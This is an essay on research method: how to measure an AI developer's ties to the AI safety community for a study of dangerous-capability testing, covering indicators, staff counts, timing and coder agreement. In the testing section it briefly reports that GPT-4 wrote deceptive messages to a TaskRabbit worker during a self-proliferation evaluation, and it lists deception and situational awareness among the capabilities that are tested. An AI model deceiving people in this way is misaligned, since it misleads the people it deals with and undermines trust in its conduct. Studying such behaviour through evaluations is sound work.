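# How to measure an AI developer's ties to the AI safety community

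## Why a study needs a measure of ties

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organizations and funders who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Some developers, meaning firms that train large general-purpose AI models, have close ties to the community because they hire from it, take its money or sign its statements. Others have hardly any ties. A researcher can compare these two groups to learn whether the community changed how developers test for dangerous capabilities, but she first needs a rule for assigning each firm to a group.

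It is hard to write a rule for deciding which developers are weakly tied to the AI safety community. A tie is a recorded link between a developer and the community through people, money, public statements or agreements, and a developer may have one kind without the others. There are also so few developers that reclassifying one can change a study's result. "Weakly tied" therefore means only that a developer falls below the cut-off of a stated measure on a stated date.

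### Who belongs to the community

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk (the risk that an event ends humanity or permanently cripples its future), and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this concern into five technical research problems. *Mind the Gap!* also attributes a large role in the field's later development to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has funded much AI safety work.

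Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the AI safety community as an epistemic community, roughly a set of people who share both moral convictions and a way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied its career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to describe close-knit networks that rely on trust and reputation and have a good deal of policy influence for their size. Even *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is sharply hostile to the community, describes it in much the same way and adds that its funding networks overlap.

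Where people in the AI safety community work is important for a study of ties. According to an outline of Ahmed's research from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), they work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organizations. The community has no membership roll, so a researcher has to recognise it by its institutions.

Many of these are alignment organizations, bodies outside the developers whose main work is making advanced AI safe or evaluating its dangers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians who might enter the field, lists the Alignment Research Center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR AI among others. METR and Apollo Research, which test other people's models, are also alignment organizations. Training programmes such as MATS and SPAR bring in newcomers by pairing them with mentors for a first research project.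 Funders include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Math for AI safety* also counts the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as a funder, so these categories overlap. The community also includes the developers' own safety teams.

Developers' own safety teams make it hard to say who belongs to the community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which assembled a large collection of AI safety papers, listed Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta among the organizations that represent such work, alongside the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. That list is sensible for collecting papers, but using it in a study of ties would be circular, because a developer inside the community has a tie to it by definition. Meta, for example, would count as part of the community because of its research output. One workable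 choice is to count the safety team as part of the community and the rest of the firm as the developer whose ties need measuring. Other choices are defensible, but the study has to state the one it makes.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capability testing checks, usually before release, whether a model could do severe harm if somebody tried to use it that way. For example, testers might check whether it could talk an amateur through making a pathogen, break into a company's network, or copy itself onto other machines and keep running there.

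Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) stated the idea early and fully in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They list nine capabilities worth testing for: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. They separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and assign the second question to "alignment evaluations". Both differ from the checks for racial bias, toxicity or copied text that were already common in 2023. They note that very few evaluations at the time deliberately targeted extreme risks.

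The tests vary widely in form. ARC Evals, then a team at the Alignment Research Center and now the independent organization METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 test, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit. Other tests resemble exams. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols and compares the model's score with those of twelve scientists with PhDs.

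This practice is a good outcome for the study because it is so closely identified with the community. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, calls evaluations the community's flagship project, and means this as a criticism. *Whose Safety?* claims that the community's way of assessing catastrophic harm has shaped the safety frameworks that developers publish. Contact was close by 2023, when people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues with people from the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But this contact doesn't show whether the community taught the firms to test, or the firms already wanted to test and recruited people who knew how.

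### The comparison

Developers with few ties can help answer that question. If they test for dangerous capabilities in much the same way as developers with strong ties, the practice may have arisen without the community, for example from commercial caution or legal duty. If they do not test, the community may have contributed to the practice.

The field consists of eleven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (including its research unit Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine of them. The table shows the institute's record of what each of the nine had published about its flagship model by 3 June 2026 in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI research and development,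 and scheming or misalignment.

| Developer | Model | Published testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | All four areas |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | All four areas |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All four areas |
| Meta | Muse Spark | All four areas |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Three areas, nothing on AI research and development |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Refers to evaluations but gives no details |
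| DeepSeek | V4 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None |
| Microsoft | – | Outside the nine |
| Amazon | – | Outside the nine |

For Microsoft and Amazon, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a partial substitute. The edition from when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 lists twelve developers that had published such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. However, a policy describes what a firm intends to do, so researchers who want to know what Microsoft and Amazon tested will have to read the documents the firms released with their models.

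The record needs careful reading even for the nine. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic used the same benchmark as part of its risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute did not count Z.ai's score as risk assessment. In its summary, the institute praises Alibaba for disclosing more about misalignment than its peers, but its table on testing lists nothing for Alibaba on misalignment. "None" means that a developer published nothing, though it could have tested in private. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot verify their claims.

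The Future of Life Institute, which keeps the record, is itself part of the community as defined above. One of its seven graders, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatures are a candidate measure of ties. The evidence is still usable, since most of it comes from the developers' own documents, but these connections are a reason to work from those documents rather than from the institute's letter grades.

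Even if the record is sound, it is inconclusive evidence for or against the community's influence. A weakly tied developer that tests may have copied the practice from firms with stronger ties, in which case the community influenced it indirectly. xAI's tests of Grok 4.1 included virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose questions OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used. If a study classes xAI as weakly tied, xAI's testing is poor evidence that the practice arose independently. By 2026, the law is another complication, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, regardless of their ties to the community.

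A weakly tied developer may not test for reasons other than its weak ties. Three of the four developers without published details are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute points out that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. It adds that the scarcity of voluntary commitments there may partly reflect different expectations from regulators. The Chinese firms therefore differ from Anthropic in much more than their distance from the safety community. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, the fourth developer. A developer whose leaders already cared about catastrophic risk might also both run the tests and hire safety researchers, so that ties and testing go together although neither caused the other.

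A researcher needs a measure of ties to identify the firms in the weak group before she can address these difficulties, though even a good measure will not remove them.

### Five indicators, and the case of Meta

An indicator is one observable fact that a study uses as evidence of ties. Five are reasonable candidates:

- Staff origins: how many of a developer's people came from alignment organizations.
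- Funding: how much money the developer took from funders or investors with links to effective altruism.
- Signatures: how many of its people signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- Testing agreements: whether it has an agreement with a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
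- Forum membership: whether it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety that runs on its members' money.

Each is sensible to count. A signature, for instance, is evidence of contacts as well as opinions, because people passed the statement to one another. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* describes how the statement went first to a few prominent experts and then to several of the major labs, where some employees signed.

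But the indicators can disagree about the same firm, and Meta is the clearest example. When the statement came out on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as firms whose executives had signed, and noted that Meta's leaders had not. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) went further and reported that no one from Meta was on the list. Two months later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum without Meta, according to the joint announcement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Meta and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list.

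The measure of ties can change a study's result even when the developers' testing stays the same. A study might have classed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strongly tied and Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as weakly tied, with only Meta left to place. If it goes by signatures at the statement's release, Meta is weakly tied. One of the five weakly tied developers then publishes tests in all four areas, which is a counterexample to the claim that firms test only when they are close to the safety community. If the study goes by Forum membership, Meta is strongly tied, and all four strongly tied developers publish such tests while none of the four weakly tied ones does.

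Meta may have moved closer to the community in the year between the two dates, which would be a reason to go by the later fact. But joining an industry body is a different act from endorsing a claim about human extinction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules also require a firm to show that it has processes for assessing the safety of its frontier models. A developer that does no such assessment cannot join, so some of the clean pattern comes from the admission rules.

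## Defining a tie, the firm and the date before counting

Meta could fall into either group because a signature and a Forum membership are different kinds of fact, and the imaginary study had no definition of which kind it was measuring. Before collecting data, a researcher should decide which kind to measure, how far the community extends, which part of a company counts as the developer, by what date a tie must exist, and which ties to exclude because they already contain the outcome. If she makes these choices after scoring the eleven developers, she will see which options give the neater result and will find that hard to ignore.

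### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels that lead from an idea to a number. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The researcher picks one meaning and writes it down as a definition, called the systematized concept, then chooses indicators and scores each case. Here the background concept is closeness to the AI safety community, which critics, journalists and the firms understand differently. The definition might be "employs people who learned their trade at alignment organizations". The indicator would be a count of such people, and one developer's score might be 14.

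According to *Measurement Validity*, a measurement is valid when the scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept. This is often called construct validity when the concept, such as closeness, can't be observed directly. A coder can count signatories accurately and still have an invalid measure if the study is about dependence on money. Having a second coder repeat the count would catch a counting error, but not this mismatch.

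### How far the community extends

The narrowest sensible boundary for the AI safety community includes only alignment organizations with roots in effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues make the best case for it in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly for what we should do now) have merged into one. They treat AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, as a separate community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers worried about existential risk who built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

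A narrow boundary suits the question because dangerous capability testing is so closely identified with these people. It also gives coders a short list of institutions to check. But it makes "tied to the safety community" mean almost the same thing as "tied to effective altruism", so a developer could be in regular contact with academics who worry about catastrophic risk and still score zero.

At the other extreme, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper acknowledges that this fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also argues for an inclusive field, on the grounds that tying safety to existential risk shuts out people who work on safety for other reasons.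 Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, which they found by searching two academic databases and following citations from 11 influential papers. The most common concern in the 383 papers was noise and outliers in data, and the least common of the eight risk types was undesirable behavior, which includes research on whether an AI agent would accept correction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that engineers were working on safety without any interest in extinction. But it also shows why the broad boundary is a poor choice for a study of ties. Every large developer employs people who work on noisy data, so all of them would have ties, leaving no weakly tied group for comparison. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two web forums they call central platforms for some safety communities. A researcher who took her list of members from the 383 papers would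 miss many of the people whose influence she wants to study.

One reason to leave out AI ethics is that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them into safety and ethics by keyword, and mapped co-authorship. In 83.1% of collaborations, the co-authors were in the same category. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in networks where the labels had been shuffled at random. A developer's links to ethics researchers are therefore weak evidence of contact with safety researchers.

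The separation is less clean than the headline figure suggests, though. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a record that mixed safety and ethics keywords. *Mind the Gap!* also acknowledges that dividing the fields differently could change the numbers, and it excludes preprints, where much safety work first appears. So the result supports coding ethics ties separately, but not assuming that an ethics researcher has no safety contacts.

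A list that starts from Californian and British funders would probably omit Chinese organizations such as Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, even though both work on the safety of advanced AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would then score zero partly because nobody had checked for ties to Chinese safety groups. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* took papers from two groups at Tsinghua University, AIR and CoAI, as well as from Western laboratories. Including the Tsinghua groups could matter for Z.ai, which grew out of research at the university. The coder should list only the particular safety groups as members, since listing the whole university would give Z.ai a tie merely because its founders worked there.

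A reasonable main rule is to include any organization outside the developers whose stated main work is reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, regardless of country or funder. This is narrower than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sense of "AI safety research", and it covers Chinese organizations but not AI ethics. The researcher should publish the list of organizations before coding, then repeat the analysis with only the EA-linked ones. If a developer changes group between the two analyses, the researcher should tell readers that its grouping depends on which organizations are counted.

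### What passes between the community and a firm

A tie between a firm and the community can take several forms. The firm's staff may hear the community's ideas and learn its methods, the firm may depend on the community's money or people, or its leaders may agree with the community about the dangers of AI. These often occur together, but a study that doesn't separate them cannot explain how the community would have changed anything.

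Sociologists have worked on a similar problem for friendships. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie as a (probably linear) combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other, and the services they exchange. He sorted ties into strong, weak and absent. The tie between neighbors who only nod to each other counts as absent, as does the tie between people who know each other only by name.

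Granovetter's famous argument is about how news travels. Suppose Anna is a close friend of both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably meet, because they both spend time with Anna and are likely to have things in common. News can then get from Anna to Ben directly or through Carla. Close friendships tend to create such second routes, so they are seldom the only link between two groups of people. When two groups have only one link, it is almost always a weak one. Granovetter cited an analysis of 651 charts of who chose whom as a friend. In 90% of them, two people with a mutual friend were strangers less often than chance would predict. He was more cautious about whether information flows in proportion to the number and shortness of the paths, and noted surprisingly little evidence either way.

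A weakly tied developer can still be exposed to the community's ideas. One engineer with a friend at METR can bring the idea of dangerous capability testing into a firm that has no other contact with the community. The coder should therefore record firms with a few ties separately from firms with none she can find, even if both fall below the cut-off.

Lizardo and Jilbert (2023), in a textbook chapter also called *The Strength of Weak Ties*, summarise later research which found that weak ties work well for simple news, such as who is hiring, while strong ties are better for complicated knowledge, such as how to use a statistical program. Anyone can read the claim that AI models might help someone make a pathogen, but it is much harder to design a test with virologists, run it and interpret the score. If the community's contribution was mainly know-how, former staff of alignment organizations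 should matter more than conference contacts.

Tie strength is difficult to measure even in friendships. *Measuring Tie Strength* (Marsden and Campbell, 1984) used survey data and found that strength may have two separate aspects, time spent and depth. How close people felt was the best indicator of strength, while the frequency and duration of contact caused problems as indicators. Facts that only make a friendship likely, such as being neighbours, were not especially closely related to its strength. A firm cannot feel close to anyone, so the best indicator is unavailable here, but the distinction between a tie and the facts that make one likely still applies. For example, an office in San Francisco makes contact with safety researchers more likely, so a coder who counted it would be scoring an opportunity for ties.

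The same warning applies to shared belief. The textbook chapter *Tie Strength* objects to confusing the strength of a tie with things that usually accompany it, such as similarity. Two executives who have never met may both fear extinction from AI because they read the same book. Belief is also hard to use as a test of membership because members disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to the standard views, such as the view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. The interviews are enough to show that a developer can disagree with the standard account and still be in close contact with the field, though 17 are too few to show how common each view is.

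*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three processes that make organizations resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as a funder who can withhold money. Normative pressure comes through professions, when people bring the standards of their occupation into a new job. In the mimetic process, an organization that is unsure what to do copies others. The AI safety community could therefore change a developer through coercive pressure if it funds the developer, and through normative pressure if its members work there. Copying requires no tie to the community, since any firm can read a rival's published test results.

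The five indicators measure different contents:

| Indicator | What it mainly measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff origins | Exposure to ideas and know-how | Contacts of staff who never worked at an alignment organization |
| Funding | Dependence on money | Influence that involves no payment |
| Signatures | Shared belief among those who signed | Close contact with people who disagreed or stayed silent |
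| Testing agreements | Working contact with government testers | Contact with the rest of the community |
| Forum membership | Contact with other developers | Contact with anyone outside the industry |

Exposure and dependence are the better definitions of a tie for a study of influence, because each implies a way that the tie would change the firm. Shared belief is more useful for checking the rival explanation that leaders' existing concern led to both the hiring and the testing.

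### Google or Google DeepMind

Google counts as one of the eleven developers, although other sources divide it. *Bridging the Gap* lists DeepMind and Google Research separately, and the Center for AI Safety's press release on the 2023 statement names both Google and Google DeepMind. But Google joined the Frontier Model Forum as a single founding member.

Any per-employee measure of ties depends on whether the developer is defined as Google DeepMind or Google. Safety researchers are a noticeable share of Google DeepMind's staff, but Google has one of the world's largest workforces, so counting all its employees reduces the measure to nearly zero. The study still has to include Google, because the parent company signs agreements and controls the budget.

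A workable unit is the part of the company that trains the flagship model and reports on its tests, which for Google is Google DeepMind. The coder can enter a tie that belongs to the parent, such as Forum membership, in a separate column marked as inherited. She should never enter Google and Google DeepMind as two rows, because that would count one set of decisions twice. There are so few developers that one extra firm that has strong ties and runs tests would make the link between ties and testing look noticeably stronger.

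The rule also treats partners as separate firms. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI but trains its own models, so OpenAI's ties do not automatically count as Microsoft's. When a developer buys a smaller firm, that firm joins the unit from the day the purchase closes, but only for the people who stay. A developer can also take over a team without buying the company, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own models. Any ties those people had count as Microsoft's only from that month.

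### Ties have to come first

A tie can explain a safety practice only if it existed before the practice began. Testing can also create ties, because a firm that sets up a testing programme needs people to run it and is likely to recruit some from alignment organizations. If the ties are counted after those hires, they could appear to explain the testing even though the testing came first.

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for self-proliferation before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's executives signed the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, too late for their signatures to explain why OpenAI allowed the test. The signatures may reflect views the executives had held for years, but to show that, the researcher needs a source from before the test, such as an interview or an essay.

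A common cutoff date for all developers avoids overstating the ties of those that have never tested. If each count stopped on the day of the developer's own first test, these developers would have no cutoff. Their ties would go on accumulating up to the present while the count for OpenAI stopped before March 2023, so they would look closer to the community than they were when the testers started.

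However, that date cannot be very early. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all started in 2023, so they are ineligible on any date in 2022, when they would score zero only because they did not exist. A study of all eleven firms has to use a later date, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked with ARC Evals. Such a study can examine which firms tested later on, but not how the practice began. A history of two or three firms would be more useful for that.

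One possible timing rule is the following:

- Count a tie only if a dated source shows that it began by 31 December 2024.
- Score only the testing of models released on or after 1 July 2025.
- Record when each tie ended, if it did.

The six-month gap gives new staff or funders some time to have an effect. Its length is a judgement, so the researcher should also try a longer one. End dates matter because some effects of a tie outlast it and others don't. A firm can keep what it learned from an employee after she leaves, so an ended tie can still count as exposure. A funder that has sold its stake can no longer use it to influence the firm, so the tie should stop counting as dependence.

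Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. Under this rule, that is early enough for its 2026 tests of Muse Spark but too late for any test it ran before joining. Meeting the date rule does not by itself make membership a fair indicator.

### When the tie already contains the outcome

Some ties include the practice that the study is meant to explain. If a developer could not have the tie without already doing the practice, the indicator has outcome overlap and does not belong in the measure.

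If a club admits only firms that test, its members will test more than outsiders even if the club never influenced anyone, and more data would not fix this. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, which applies Adcock and Collier's framework to causal research, has researchers go from concept to indicator to score twice, once for the treatment and once for the outcome. Writing out ties (the treatment) and testing (the outcome) on separate sheets makes it easier to spot a requirement that appears on both.

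Most staff ties pass because a developer can have them without running tests. For example, it can hire a researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI to study how models represent concepts. The indicator fails if the coder counts only former METR employees who now run the developer's dangerous capability tests, because a firm without tests has no such jobs. The coding rule should therefore count people by where they came from, regardless of what they do now. Investment also passes, unless the investor made testing a condition of the money. Signed statements pass because anyone can sign one without running a test. Forum membership is doubtful because the admission rules may require testing, and the terms of testing agreements need a close reading for the same reason.

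A coder's opinion of a firm can also introduce overlap. Closeness to the safety community is different from good conduct, and a firm can have one without the other. An example from outside AI development is Sam Bankman-Fried, who was one of the community's largest funders in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. None of Meta's leaders signed the 2023 statement, yet the company published tests of Muse Spark in all four areas. A coder who thinks Meta is careless may read an ambiguous employment record as no tie, while one who admires Anthropic may count a similar record as a tie. Removing the developer's name from the documents, where possible, helps to prevent this, as does having different people score the ties and the testing.

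The same caution applies when the researcher checks her finished measure. Adcock and Collier describe a form of validation that starts from a well-established hypothesis and checks whether the new measure gives the results it predicts. She cannot validate her measure by showing that strongly tied developers test more, because that is the hypothesis under investigation, and a measure chosen because it confirms the hypothesis cannot then be used to test it. She needs a different expectation, for example that developers with many former staff of alignment organizations write more papers with those organizations on subjects other than testing. If they do not, she should doubt the staff count before she uses it to explain anything.

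## Counting staff who came from alignment organizations

Where a developer's staff used to work is the most direct evidence of its exposure to the AI safety community. Brookings argues that technical staff at AI firms can shape the technology in many small ways and influence who else is hired. A former METR employee could therefore change a developer's testing without personally running a test, for example by convincing a manager that a test is worth delaying a release for.

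Developers rarely publish where their staff used to work, so a researcher has to assemble the count from public records. Because these counts are small, one loose rule about whom to include can double them.

### Building the count

The coder first lists the source organizations, using the boundary the study has already set. Each entry needs the organization's former names, or a search for METR will miss people who left when it was still ARC Evals. The list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is a convenient first draft, with 70 technical and 45 non-technical entries. It needs cleaning before use because it includes the developers' own safety teams, has only one Chinese group on the technical side, and in one version has the research group Apart Research twice.

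Meta's recent hires show how much the count depends on this list. In June 2026, Meta hired the three co-founders of the security start-up Virtue AI (Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo) and several of their colleagues, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*. Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026) reports that Song became Meta's vice-president of AI research. McAleese lists both Virtue AI and Song's own research group, so a coder who uses his list would count several of Meta's hires as coming from the community, including one in a senior post. The main rule counts only organizations whose stated main work is reducing catastrophic risk. Virtue AI probably does not qualify, because it works on protecting AI agents from attack. Meta had published its tests of Muse Spark before it made these hires, so they cannot explain the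 tests.

The coder also has to decide how long someone must have worked at an alignment organization to be counted. Six months of paid work is a reasonable minimum, since it excludes most internships. Training programmes need a separate column. MATS lasts twelve weeks, and many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If an Anthropic researcher mentors a fellow whom Anthropic then hires, some of the fellow's training came from Anthropic itself.

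The coder then needs a roster of everyone who worked for each developer on the cut-off date, 31 December 2024. People who came from an alignment organization but left the developer before that date go in a separate column for ended ties. Using the same date for every developer matters because researchers change employers so often. Ruoming Pang joined Meta from Apple in July 2025 and left for OpenAI about seven months later, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026). A coder who compiled Meta's roster in January 2026 and OpenAI's in March would count him twice. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in 2026 after working at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and had moved to Meta by August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

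LinkedIn profiles and company web pages supply most of the names, and author lists on papers add people who have no profile. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,439 papers about generative AI to compare research from five developers and six universities. A collection that large would give a coder many names, but only of people who publish, and this one omits six of the eleven developers.

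Author lists can also lead a coder to record the wrong job for someone. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) notes in its acknowledgements that Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was written. It also lists Jeff Clune as a senior research advisor to Google DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield as a senior policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. The coder should confirm each job from a dated profile and leave advisors off the roster unless the developer was their main employer.

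Job advertisements are a poor substitute for a staff roster because, as Epoch AI warns in its analysis of them, they show which roles a company wants to fill but reveal little about the people it already employs. Commercial career records are more useful. For example, Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) uses figures on hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. Buying such records saves months of work, but the coder should still check a sample against the original profiles.

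### Matching careers without inventing ties

Once both lists are ready, the coder compares each person's earlier jobs with the source organizations. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used a similar method on a larger scale to trace moves between universities and companies in both directions. It found a net flow into industry, with Google the leading destination. A few mistaken matches hardly affect a result like that because universities employ so many researchers, but they can badly distort a count of staff from alignment organizations, which are tiny by comparison.

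Suppose 10 of a developer's 1,000 employees came from alignment organizations. An automated search finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, or about 10 people. More than half of the roughly 18 names it returns are then wrong. False matches often happen because people share a name. Chinese names with different characters often look identical in Latin letters, as with Bo Li. The coder should require a second matching fact, such as a degree or a co-author, before accepting anyone.

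A second coder should check every positive match and a random sample of the negatives, without seeing the first coder's answers. Plain percentage agreement makes this check look better than it is. Suppose two coders read the same 200 profiles and each marks 10 people as former alignment staff, but only 5 names appear on both lists. They agree on 190 of the 200 profiles, or 95%, mostly because nearly everyone is an easy "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

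κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. That is too low to continue. The coders should find out why they disagreed, rewrite the rule and try again on new profiles.

The study should publish totals and keep names private. A past job is weak evidence of what someone believes, and a list naming employees with supposed sympathies could harm them at work. A total of one can still identify a person, so a band such as "one to four" is safer, with zero reported separately.

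### Whom to count, and out of how many

Counting all staff who once worked at an alignment organization fits the definition of exposure best. Counting only the safety team is quicker, but it suffers from outcome overlap and misses people elsewhere in the firm. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His resignation shows that people who take these risks seriously work outside safety teams, and a former METR employee might too, though it is no evidence that Coxon himself ever worked at an alignment organization.

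Leaders are worth counting separately because they can order a test or delay a release, and they are easier to trace. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) follows the movement of people between AI labs, with separate sections on the founding of xAI and the personnel behind Mistral. Such case histories suit a handful of founders, but they cannot show what proportion of a workforce came from the AI safety community. A developer may have only ten people in senior posts, so one appointment can change the proportion of its leaders who came from that community by ten percentage points.

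The choice of denominator can matter as much, because dividing by all staff makes a developer look less connected to the safety community whenever it hires for unrelated roles such as sales. In late 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 within the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. If Anthropic had started the year with ten people from alignment organizations, kept them all and hired no others, their share would have fallen from 11.8% to 3.3%.

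Technical staff are a better comparison group, though it is hard to decide who counts as technical. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) describes how Anthropic avoids a sharp distinction between researchers and engineers, while Meta tends to give the title "research scientist" even to people who do a lot of engineering. Microsoft separates the researchers in its research division from the applied scientists in its product teams. Counting only people with "research" in their title will therefore include different kinds of jobs at each firm. It is safer to include everyone who builds, trains or tests models, whatever their title.

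A hypothetical pair of firms shows how these choices can reverse a result:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 200 | 5,000 |
| Technical staff | 150 | 1,000 |
| Staff from alignment organizations | 10 | 40 |
| Share of all staff | 5% | 0.8% |
| Share of technical staff | 6.7% | 4% |

Firm B has four times as many people from the community, but they make up a larger share of Firm A's staff. Firm A counts as weakly tied if the cut-off is 20 people, and Firm B does if it is 2% of all staff. If the cut-off is 2% of technical staff, neither firm counts as weakly tied.

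Shares are useful because a large employer hires some of these people by chance. If one in every 200 people on the job market had worked at an alignment organization, random hiring would give Firm A one of them and Firm B 25. Firm A's ten would then be strong evidence that it seeks such people out, and Firm B's forty would be much weaker evidence. But designing a test for dangerous capabilities takes a small team of people who know how, and Firm B has more of them. For a study of know-how, the count is therefore the better main measure, with the share of technical staff as a check. A study of office culture should reverse that order, because ten people can influence the culture among 150 colleagues more easily than forty can among a thousand.

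### What the published figures measure

MATS keeps some of the best records of where newcomers to the field go. In 2025 it claimed that about 80% of the alumni who finished before that year worked on AI safety or security. They included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other employers. That total includes staff at a government body and several alignment organizations as well as at developers. An alumnus who joins METR stays within the safety community and does not tie any developer to it, so the total cannot be used to rank the eleven firms.

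A later MATS survey, answered by 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, does not solve this problem. MATS cautions that engaged and successful people were more likely to respond. Among the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organization and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Few people hold two full-time jobs, so the categories must overlap, and a coder cannot tell how many of the 18 worked for a developer. The answers about what alumni gained are more helpful. Thirty-two credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that such staff bring know-how and contacts to an employer.

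McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones in 2025. He posted two versions of the estimate, with 604 and 620 active technical workers. He found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff largely from their websites.

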